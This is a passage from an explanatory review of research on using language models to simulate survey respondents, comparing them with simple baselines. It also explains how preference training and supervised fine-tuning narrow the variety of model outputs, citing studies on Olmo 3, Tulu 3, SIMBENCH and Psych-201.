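A correlation can have the same weakness as accuracy if researchers calculate it across questions instead of across people. Some questions get high answers from nearly everyone and others get low ones, so a predictor can correlate well with a person's answers just by reproducing that difference. Ahn and colleagues checked this for 1,567 participants in the Columbia study. Across the questions each person answered, the twins' answers correlated with the person's at 0.35 on average, compared with 0.42 for each question's average answer.

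Another well-known project is harder to assess. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. They reported that the agents matched people's answers on a long-running social survey about 85% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report in *Synthetic Personalities* that agents given only demographic facts reached 74%, so the interviews seem to have added far more than the 500 answers did in the Columbia study. But Peng and colleagues point out that the data aren't public, which makes it hard to know how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The project also didn't report an item-mean baseline, and neither did any of the other five studies in Ahn and colleagues' review that compared models with individuals across several questions.

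### Noodles and fake watches

Simple baselines have also beaten language models in tests of whole groups. In the Korean noodle study, the artificial predictor that gave the same pooled distribution for every promotion was an average of 0.64 packs away from the real distributions of purchase quantity. The best of the ten language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 1.47 packs away.

The models did worse than *Beyond Averages* suggests when it describes them as matching averages but missing distributions. The pooled predictor also came closer to the average purchase under each promotion, missing by 0.58 packs, compared with 0.73 for the best model. Two of the ten models had less realistic distributions than a predictor that gave everyone the average, although the paper describes all ten as falling between the two artificial predictors.

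The models did much better at predicting which brand people would choose. Qwen2.5-VL-72B missed each brand's share by 5.5 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the pooled predictor. Promotions had a large effect on brand choice, so a predictor that ignored them did badly. The prompts also included each person's stated brand preferences. Promotions had little effect on quantity, so the models had less to gain from knowing about them.

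The researchers scored the pooled predictor on the same answers it used, which gave it an advantage. Those answers came from only 52 people, all in their twenties, and a new sample of 52 people wouldn't have matched the original perfectly either.

Asking the models to reason before answering made their distributions less realistic. Averaged over all the models and types of question, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers was 0.264 without reasoning, 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 when the prompt set out steps to follow. The difference between the two kinds of reasoning is tiny. The researchers suggest that writing a justification commits the model to one answer, but they didn't test this explanation.

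An older study shows how a lenient test can hide the same problem. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) used questions such as "Is a fake watch still a watch?" People had rated 798 adjective-noun combinations from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). A model passed on a combination if its rating was within one standard deviation of the human average, after rounding.

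The best models passed on up to 95% of combinations. But only one model, Llama 3 70B, beat the researchers' fixed rule of answering 5 for adjectives like "useful" and 3 for adjectives like "fake", whatever the noun.

This test is easiest to pass when people disagree most. If half of people answer 1 and half answer 5, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so every possible answer passes. The fixed rule benefits from this because it gives 3 whenever opinions are likely to vary.

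Ross and colleagues then compared the probabilities that models gave to the five answers with the shares of people who chose them. The fixed rule now did worse than giving every answer an equal share, with a divergence of 0.40 compared with 0.34. Llama 3 70B did much better overall, at 0.17, but for adjectives like "fake" it scored 0.26, worse than the 0.20 for equal shares. By the researchers' cut-off, the model's distributions resembled people's for 75% of the combinations. It failed on "homemade cat", where people's ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 4 but the model put nearly all its probability on 5.

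### A German panel where personal detail helped

The best evidence that models can do more than predict averages comes from Kinzinger and Hartmann's study of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. They used three open models to build twins of 500 participants. The personas started with 38 demographic facts and grew to include up to 728 other answers. The twins then answered 183 questions that the researchers held back.

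Qwen 3 had the highest person-level correlation, 0.590, which is three times the Columbia study's average. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 0.788. Personal information also improved accuracy much more than in the Columbia study. In one set-up, Qwen 3's accuracy was 0.65 to 0.66 with an empty persona and 0.762 with the full one. The gain was almost 0.11, compared with 0.014 for the Columbia twins.

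From the shortest persona to the longest, correlation still rose more than accuracy, by an average of 0.22 compared with 0.05. When Gemma 4 received the last quarter of the extra answers, however, its correlation fell from 0.542 to 0.502 even though its accuracy rose from 0.772 to 0.788.

When the persona contained a person's original answers instead of a written summary of them, Gemma 4's accuracy rose by 6.2 points on average and Ministral 3's by 7.2, but their correlations hardly changed. The summaries were less exact about which point on the scale a person had chosen. One woman had chosen the lowest of six points for whether she gets annoyed when others take her attention away, and her summary said only that she doesn't get annoyed. The original answers may have helped the models choose the right part of the scale without giving them much more information about how people differed.

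Reasoning had a different effect here than in the noodle study. It raised the average correlation by 0.07 for Qwen 3 and 0.04 for Gemma 4, and left Ministral 3's about the same. Reasoning about a long persona may help a model tell people apart, even if reasoning makes its answers less varied when it has little information about each person.

#### Why were the correlations so high?

Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German data contain more information about individuals than Twin-2K-500 does. The choice of test questions probably matters at least as much, because with only the 38 demographic facts, the German twins' correlations were already between 0.25 and 0.36, higher than the Columbia twins' correlations with 500 answers.

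Many of the German questions were about people's circumstances, such as work, income, housing and migration, and only about 4% were about attitudes, values and personality. The researchers also chose the test questions at random from the same pool as the persona questions. They removed near-duplicates, but a persona could still contain several answers on the same subject as a test question. Someone's job and working hours predict their income much better than they predict how that person will react to a new advertisement, which is closer to what the Columbia study asked.

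The result therefore fits Ahn and colleagues' finding that twins do best when the persona is closely related to the question. It's encouraging for a company that wants to fill gaps in its customer records, but weaker evidence that twins can predict reactions to something new. The correlations also cover only the questions with ordered or numerical answers, about half of them all.

#### Questions with one dominant answer

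Kinzinger and Hartmann argue that Qwen 3 scored 0.65 with an empty persona because many questions have one very common answer, which the model can often find without knowing anything about the person. To see where personal information helped, they sorted the questions into three groups by how well the model did with an empty persona. Going from the shortest persona to the longest raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest questions, 6.1 on the middle group and 2.2 on the easiest.

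This supports their explanation, but accuracy on the easiest questions started at 88.4%, which left little room for improvement. Personal information still helped somewhat on those questions, since the gain of 2.2 points removed about a fifth of the remaining error.

The sorting also depends on the model's performance, not on how much people agreed. A question can be hard because people give many different answers, or because nearly everyone gives the same answer and the model predicts a different one. In the second case, a persona could raise accuracy just by indicating what kind of people are in the survey. For example, the German panel includes many refugees and migrants, whose usual answers may differ from what a model would predict for Germans in general. The persona would then improve the model's prediction of the average answer, which would look like better knowledge of individuals.

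An item-mean baseline would separate these two effects, but the study doesn't report one. The best twins would probably beat it on the ordered and numerical questions. A model whose answers vary as much as people's has a smaller squared error than the baseline only if its correlation with their answers is above 0.5. Qwen 3's answers varied about that much on average, and at a correlation of 0.59, its squared error would be about 18% smaller than the baseline's if its averages were right. The Columbia twins' correlation was only about 0.2, far below 0.5.

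## How does alignment tuning make a model's outputs less varied?

Alignment tuning can narrow a model's outputs in several ways. Preference training can make a model almost always give the kind of answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred, and raters tend to favor familiar text. Models trained on a few other models' answers pick up those models' habits. Most of the evidence comes from free text, such as stories, summaries and answers to questions, rather than rating scales.

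### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

In standard preference training, developers use raters' choices between pairs of answers to assign every answer a reward, which is higher for the kind raters tend to choose. They then train the model to produce high-reward answers, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which measures how much their probabilities differ.

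If training fully succeeds, the probability of each answer is proportional to:

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β (beta) is the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started and makes differences in reward matter less.

Now take two answers, A and B. Dividing one probability by the other gives the odds between them:

odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

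Developers usually set the rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which exp(reward of A − reward of B) equals the raters' odds, meaning the share who prefer A divided by the share who prefer B. Substituting this gives:

odds of A over B = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often, 60% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1. The odds that a rater prefers A are 60/40, or 1.5. Raising 1.5 to the power of 1/β, which is 10, gives about 58, so the trained model gives A about 58 times for every B, or about 98% of the time.

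*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and reports that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model gives A, assuming equal starting odds.

| Share of raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
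| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Only a β of 1 reproduces the raters' shares. The starting model offers limited protection, because its odds are multiplied in only once, while the raters' odds are raised to the 10th or 100th power. If the starting model gave B nine times as often as A and 60% of raters preferred A, tuning with a β of 0.1 would still raise A from 10% to about 86% of outputs.

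This amplification can be useful. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement was probably random error. If A is the better answer and 40% of raters chose B by mistake, a model that gives A 98% of the time is an improvement. But the rewards don't record why raters disagreed, so the same calculation applies to a 60–40 split over a factual error, a choice between two synonyms or a contested political question.

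GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the training objective itself causes the narrowing, and that a better training algorithm wouldn't prevent it. Under common settings, the formula puts most of the probability on a single peak, so even training that works perfectly produces a narrow model. With a β of 0.001, for example, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000.

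When two answers have the same reward, the formula leaves the odds between them unchanged. Rewards are often equal when they depend only on whether an answer is correct. If the starting model gave one correct solution 19 times as often as another, the trained model will do the same, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues show that measuring the divergence in the opposite direction also tends to favor a single peak, although some researchers had expected it to preserve more variety.

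Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) go further in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that reward training can widen the gap between equally good answers. The model learns from the answers it produces, so it learns more from those it produces often. In their analysis, the push on each answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model gives one good answer 40% of the time, another good answer 20% of the time and a bad answer 40% of the time, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.6, so the push is 0.16 on the first good answer and 0.08 on the second, which widens the gap between them.

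Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse in variety unavoidable. However, the pressure toward it weakens as the bad answers disappear, because the remaining rewards are all close to the average. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also counteracts this pressure. How much a real model narrows this way depends on how long developers train it and what penalty they use.

### Raters prefer familiar text

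The 60–40 example assumes that raters' choices reflect what they value in an answer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters also favor text simply because it is familiar, which they call typicality bias. They base this on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before and find easy to process.

To measure familiarity, they use the probability that a base model gives to a text. They then treat the reward as the answer's true quality plus α (alpha) times the logarithm of that probability. Putting this reward into the earlier formula makes the probability of each answer proportional to:

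(starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Tuning leaves the relative odds of equally good answers unchanged if α is zero. If α is positive, it makes the more common answer even more likely, although raters have no good reason to prefer it.

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used a dataset in which raters had scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more familiar answer more helpful. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and at 0.65 using probabilities from GLM 4.5.

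An α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 give an exponent of 6.7. Two equally good answers that started at 60% and 40% would end up at 94% and 6%. This exponent applies directly only to one-token answers (a token is a word or part of a word), because the researchers measured familiarity per token. For longer answers, the exponent would be closer to 1.

The estimate may also be too high, because the more familiar of two equally correct answers may be clearer. Raters who chose it for its clarity would be responding to quality rather than familiarity.

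Typicality bias would help explain why different companies' models repeat the same things. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee, all three told the one where the coffee goes to the police because it "got mugged". Their base models were probably trained on much of the same text, so the same joke would be the most typical one for all of them.

### Learning from a few teachers

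Supervised fine-tuning instead reduces a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each example answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that when a prompt has only one example answer, the loss is lowest if the model gives that answer every time.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't inherently exaggerate majorities the way preference training does, and a model that learns from varied examples can remain varied. Suppose the examples for one prompt contain answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. The average loss is lowest, at 0.67, for a model that also gives A 60% of the time. A model that gives A 98% of the time has an average loss of 1.58.

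Developers often use other models to write the examples. Those models may have gone through alignment tuning themselves, so their answers may already be narrow. A model trained on examples from only one or two of them has little variety to imitate.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Early research focused mostly on the later stages of training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF made models' summaries less varied, both when they summarized the same text repeatedly and when they summarized different texts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) found that supervised and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of a model's word predictions and of its complete outputs.

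Supervised fine-tuning alone can make a model's outputs less varied, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Slides for the 2025 paper by Slocum and colleagues had said this doesn't happen. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released versions from every stage of post-training, which let them trace where variety was lost. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summarizing, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values.

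All the versions descend from the same base model, through three lines of training:

- **Think** models reason at length before answering. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples from just two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their supervised examples came from a wider range of sources.
- **RL-Zero** models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

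After supervised fine-tuning, the Think and Instruct models went through direct preference optimization (DPO) and then reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, but is designed to reach the same optimum described above.

The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and used another model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured semantic diversity as the average distance between embeddings. The table shows the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

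| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think models' loss of variety occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which left little for preference training to remove. For the Instruct models, a substantial share of the loss occurred at each stage. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data and recommend using examples from more than one or two teachers.

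The Instruct line's supervised stage started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, not from the base model. Training on broader data therefore restored about two fifths of the loss, so supervised fine-tuning can widen a model's answers as well as narrow them. But the two datasets also differed in other ways, such as whether the examples included reasoning, so we can't be sure that the number of teachers caused the recovery.

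The 93% for RL-Zero doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless either, because these models had also changed much less in other respects. They got 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. During reinforcement learning, the Instruct model's diversity on the same problems fell by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

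Asking the Think models to answer without reasoning made them less accurate and didn't restore the variety in their answers. The narrowness therefore came from what they had learned rather than from the reasoning they wrote before each answer.

The outputs lost variety mostly in meaning rather than wording. On the story-writing task, the Think model's vocabulary became more varied, while the semantic diversity of its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. However, a judge model preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

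Answers with similar embeddings don't always express the same opinion. This matters for surveys because two answers with nearly the same wording can belong at opposite ends of a rating scale. On the task about contested values, the Think models' semantic diversity fell by 78%, but in a separate test for logical contradictions, their answers still often contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or just inconsistency.

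#### Fewer mistakes, or fewer good answers?

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers. They measured diversity among all 16 answers to a prompt and among only the correct ones.

Suppose alignment tuning reduces diversity from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers, and from 0.22 to 0.10 among correct answers. The drop is 0.20 overall and 0.12 among correct answers, so about 60% of the loss is reduced variety among correct answers, and the rest comes from removing mistakes.

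The results differed greatly by task:

| Task | Share of the loss that was real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On the school mathematics problems, even the base model's correct answers amounted to only about 1.7 distinct solutions per prompt, so there was little variety to lose. A low share therefore doesn't mean that correct answers remained very varied.

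### Ten answers to the same question

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of another model, Qwen3-14B. Each version answered 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 1.0. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into a single group for 1.0% of questions with the base version and 28.5% with the post-trained version.

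The grouping was based on shared pairs of characters, so it mainly measured similar wording. In a larger test of 790 questions, grouping by embeddings instead raised the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 40% to 79%. Liu's checks on longer answers, of up to 200 tokens, also gave inconsistent results, with a share of 8% in a test of 50 questions and 33.5% in a test of 200.

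Other models repeated themselves much less. By the character measure, the share was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B, and 0.5% (one question out of 200) for a tuned version of Tulu 3. Training methods evidently matter a great deal, although these models also differ in size.

Liu attributes the loss to preference training because, in a version of Mistral called Zephyr, the share rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% (three of 200 questions) after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% (eight questions) after DPO. This is much weaker evidence about the stages than the Olmo study provides, and in the Think models supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss. The difference in Qwen is larger, but it combines the effects of all the model's post-training, so it can't show which stage is responsible.

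### Models can also be too varied

These studies compare tuned models with their base models, but a tuned model can give less varied answers than its base model and still give more varied answers than people do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares tuned models with people. It tests four small instruction-tuned models, two from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family, on programming problems and survey questions, which the next section covers.

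For short answers, the measure is how often two random answers to the same prompt match. If people choose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, two of their answers match 52% of the time. If a model chooses A 98% of the time, its answers match 96% of the time. The ratio of the model's match rate to people's is about 1.85. The model is too repetitive if this ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

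Programs almost never match exactly, so the researchers measured how similar they were in structure. The models' median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Further supervised fine-tuning on people's programs moved all four ratios closer to 1.

Some of Qwen's extra variety may have come from mistakes. The human programs had all passed the site's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Without a separate measure for correct programs, like the one in the Olmo study, we can't tell how much of the variety was useful.

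Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two matching rates can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's answers and the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, for example, the rates can't differ by more than 10 percentage points. A model that learns the distribution of people's answers well enough must therefore give answers that are about as varied as theirs.

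A model can have the same matching rate as people without giving the same distribution of answers. If 60% of people choose A and 60% of a model's answers are B, both have a matching rate of 52%, even though the model has the majority wrong. Fine-tuning on too few examples from the right population can also leave a model either too narrow or too varied.

### From free text to a single digit

The formula for preference training also applies to single digits. In the first example's population, 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10% of people choose the ratings 1 to 5. If raters' preferences between ratings follow those shares, twice as many prefer a 3 to a 2 as the reverse. A model that starts with equal probabilities for the five ratings and is trained on those preferences with a β of 0.1 would then answer 3 about 99.8% of the time.

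But developers mostly collect preferences about replies to ordinary requests, not about which digit an imaginary survey respondent should choose. Raters who never compare a 3 with a 4 can't directly teach the model to favor either. The full exponent for typicality bias applies to a one-token answer, but the estimate comes from ratings of helpfulness, which don't show whether people find some digits more familiar than others.

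The training could still affect digits indirectly. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism, using only multiple-choice questions. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including ones on topics not covered in training. They also increasingly took that side when answering in their own words. If effects can spread from multiple choice to free text, they may also spread from free text to multiple choice, but the experiment didn't test this.

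Some of the repetition in free text comes from its length. If a model's most likely next token has a probability of 80% at every step, the chance of producing the most likely 20-token answer is about 1%. Raising the probability to 90% raises that chance to about 12%. A single-digit rating takes only one step, so the same change would raise the chance of the most likely rating only from 80% to 90%.

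An early test with numbers gave mixed results. In the 2022 essay on mode collapse, text-davinci-002 kept answering 97 to one prompt. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later model trained with RLHF didn't do this on the same prompt.

Removing mistakes is also a weaker justification for making survey answers less varied, because opinion questions usually have no correct answer. Losing some variety may still do little harm, since variation unrelated to the persona usually makes predictions of individuals worse.

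The biggest difference is that most free-text studies repeat the same prompt, while a survey gives the model a different persona each time. A survey's answers can still vary enough overall even if the model gives repetitive answers to each prompt. In the Lithuanian workplace audit, the problem was instead that the model gave similar answers for different personas.

Dierking and colleagues' experiment suggests how training could make outputs less varied. As the models received deliberately one-sided training, they became worse at answering from the other side's perspective when told to, usually because they could no longer recognize which option matched it. Multiple-choice answers were affected first, and some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words. A model that responds less to instructions to take another perspective might also respond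 less to personas. However, commercial models learn from a much wider mix of goals and values than the models in this experiment did.

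## Is alignment tuning the cause of narrow ratings, or are they a reasonable best guess?

Both explanations are partly right. Ratings become much narrower during post-training, mostly at the supervised stage rather than during preference training. But personas contain so little information about most opinions that good guesses about each person should also fall in a narrow range, often narrower than that of the models' answers.

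### Five versions of one model

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* has the most direct test, because it compares five versions of one open model. The first is the base model, Llama 3.1 70B. The next three are Tulu 3 versions, which successively add supervised fine-tuning, preference training by DPO, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The fifth is the DPO version trained further on World Values Survey answers.

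Each version received the personas of real respondents in 12 countries and predicted the same 10,000 answers to six questions that did not appear in the extra training. The models always gave their most probable answer (greedy decoding). The study counts a prediction as accurate only if it exactly matches the respondent's answer.

| Version | Exact matches | Average gap in points | Spread ratio | Wasserstein distance |
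|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 49.7% | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| DPO version with survey training | 57.9% | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Supervised fine-tuning halved the spread of the model's answers. Preference training, which is usually blamed for the narrowing, restored a little of it. The base model's answers had varied too much, so losing some spread could have made them more realistic, but they lost too much, and their Wasserstein distance from people's answers rose from 0.52 to 0.71.

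The study concludes that the supervised stage removed half of the spread for almost no gain in accuracy, since exact matches rose by only 0.9 points. But the average gap fell by 17%, from 1.12 points to 0.93. Exact matches don't measure how far off a wrong answer is, and the base model's wrong answers were often further off, so some of the lost variety was error.

Meta's post-trained version of the same base model had a spread ratio of 0.71 and an average gap of 0.92. Narrowing is therefore not unique to Tulu, although its extent depends on how developers train the model.

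Some of the drop from 1.22 to 0.59 could come from a change of prompt. The tuned versions got a chat prompt telling them to answer exactly as the person would. A base model can't reliably follow instructions, so it got the profile, the question and a space for a number. The base model gave a usable rating 9,988 times out of 10,000, so garbled replies can't explain its wide spread, but it may have varied its ratings for reasons unrelated to the persona. The tuned versions shared a prompt, so this problem doesn't affect comparisons among them.

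*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found the same order of events with requests such as "Name a tree." In a smaller Tulu 3 model, the entropy of the answers fell from 3.92 bits to 2.93 after supervised fine-tuning and barely changed afterward. In Olmo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 3.19 bits to 1.35, and the later stages lowered it only to 1.09.

Parikh also checked how much of the drop in entropy was just the model learning to answer the question. For each request, he took the handful of answers that were most popular across 105 models and compared the probabilities that each version gave them. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of cases, compared with 17% by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but raised the favorite's average share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58. This change is much smaller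 than the drop in entropy suggests. Supervised fine-tuning seems mainly to have given more probability to answers the model already favored.

### Does training on survey answers help?

The version with survey training was the most accurate of the 16 models in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, but its answers were narrower than those of any earlier Tulu version. Its 57.9% accuracy is also less impressive beside two simple baselines. Always giving the most common answer to each question would match 52.6% of people, and giving the most common answer in each country would match 63.2%. The country figure is slightly inflated because it is calculated from the same answers it predicts. The paper describes every model as falling between these baselines, but 12 of the 16 scored below 52.6%.

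The method of survey training matters. The study trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in several ways:

| Training of Qwen 3.5 9B | Exact matches | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No survey training | 38.4% | 0.73 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on people's answers | 52.9% | 0.68 |
| DPO on pairs of people's answers | 53.0% | 0.62 |
| Reward for popular answers | 47.5% | 0.21 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised exact matches by almost the same amount, but DPO reduced spread about twice as much. In each DPO pair, the preferred answer was the respondent's own and the rejected one came from somebody else. Unlike ordinary preference data, these pairs compared one rating directly with another. The penalty strength, β, was 0.05, so if training fully succeeded, a 60–40 split among respondents would lead the model to give the majority answer more than 99.9% of the time. DPO did better on Wasserstein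 distance, with 0.73 compared with 0.89 for supervised fine-tuning.

The last row comes from an attempt to preserve the distribution. The reward for an answer was higher the more common that answer was among people in the same country. Always giving the most common answer maximizes this reward, so the spread collapsed. The reward didn't depend on anyone's moral preferences or liking for familiar text, so optimizing the model to find the single best answer was enough to cause the collapse.

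Training on survey data can also make a model's answers more varied. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), fine-tuning on earlier survey data increased the variances, bringing them closer to people's. But the answers were still far from realistic, and for both fine-tuned models a statistical test detected a difference from people's answers on at least 21 of the 22 main questions.

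### A gap that opens between countries

Post-training narrowed answers much more for some countries than for others. The table divides the 12 countries into five rich Western ones (Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States) and the other seven (Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria).

| Version | Spread ratio, five Western countries | Spread ratio, other seven |
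|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version with survey training | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model shows no gap, and the supervised stage creates a large one. Accuracy scores don't reveal it. The version with survey training matched 59.5% of answers in the seven non-Western countries and 55.8% in the Western ones, even though it represented disagreement worse in the non-Western countries.

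*The Limits of Simulated Societies* suggests that models may have been trained on less text about the seven non-Western countries, but it didn't measure this. The prompts were also all in English, although many respondents had answered in other languages. Neither point explains why the gap was missing from the base model, which was trained on the same text and also prompted in English. Post-training may make a model default to one typical answer when it has little training text about a group.

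The gap isn't inevitable. It was between 0.20 and 0.43 for every post-trained model outside the small Qwen family, but at most 0.08 for Qwen, both before survey training and after supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reward training.

### Where people agree and where they don't

A much wider comparison suggests that tuning helps on some questions and hurts on others. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas, and tested how well 45 models predict the share of people choosing each option. A score of 100 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than giving every option an equal share.

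For 13 pairs of base and tuned models, the researchers compared the gain from tuning with how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement by entropy, scaled from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (answers are spread equally). Tuning added up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement rose, reached zero at about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. The correlation between disagreement and the average gain was −0.94.

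A yes-or-no question with an entropy of 0.8 has a split of about 76 to 24. The five-point example from earlier, with shares of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%, has an entropy of 0.91. Base models would therefore tend to have the advantage on many ordinary rating questions.

That advantage may not reflect much knowledge of what people think. A prediction of equal shares for every answer gets closer to the truth as people's answers become more evenly spread, so a model with flat predictions will look best on divisive questions. Many of the base models were close to making such predictions. The best of them scored 15.9 overall, and Llama 3.1 70B scored only 1.2.

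Hu and colleagues also read the base models' predictions from the probabilities they gave to each option, but asked the tuned models to state percentages. A tuned model's score therefore measures how well it can estimate disagreement, not how varied its own answers would be. When the researchers read the tuned models' probabilities instead, the scores dropped sharply, often to far below zero, and the base models did much better. This gap is some of the strongest evidence that tuning distorts the probabilities behind a model's answers, because a difference in method can't explain it.

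*Speak vs. Know* (2026) also found that the percentages models state match the shape of human opinion better than the probabilities that determine their answers do. Tuned models evidently retain some information about how people disagree, but it doesn't show when they answer as one person.

Hu and colleagues estimated that tuning raised scores by 4.72 points on average. They split this into a loss of 1.74 points from less varied predictions and a gain of 6.46 points from everything else. The split depends on a statistical model of how variety affects the score, and the 6.46-point gain includes any benefit from letting tuned models state percentages. Still, the estimates show how a tuned model can lose variety and become a better simulator overall.

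The researchers attribute the loss to reward-based training, which favors a single peak. Their scores for OLMo 2, an open model family, suggest that it happens earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 13.8 as a base model, −20.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 9.4 after preference training. The 32-billion model fell from 15.9 to 11.3 and then rose to 19.8, while the 7-billion model got worse at both steps. The first step also includes the switch to stated percentages, which may explain some of the drop. The preference training step doesn't include that switch, and it improved the scores of two of the three models.

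### More than a loss of randomness

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tuned models are worse at predicting what people do in psychology experiments. Its dataset, Psych-201, has transcripts of sessions with 208,021 participants, who made nearly 26 million choices. For each choice, the researchers give the model everything the participant has seen and done so far and record the probability it assigns to what the participant did next.

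Post-training made these predictions worse in all three model families, in almost every direct comparison. The effects were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the effect of instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

Overconfidence could explain this even if the model's most likely answer stayed the same. If 60% of people choose A, a model that gives A a probability of 98% gets a worse score than one that gives it 60%, as in the earlier example of supervised fine-tuning. But both models would predict A and be right 60% of the time.

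Binz and colleagues used this to test whether a loss of randomness was the whole problem. If it were, tuned models should pick the right choice at least as often as base models. They picked it less often in the experiments with a fixed set of options. Tuning must therefore have changed which answer the models gave the highest probability, and it may also have raised the probability of the top answer.

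The largest losses were in reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that training to give correct answers overwrites the mistakes and shortcuts that a base model learned from people's writing. An equivalent effect on ratings would make the average wrong as well as the spread narrow, as with the digital twins that gave too many correct answers.

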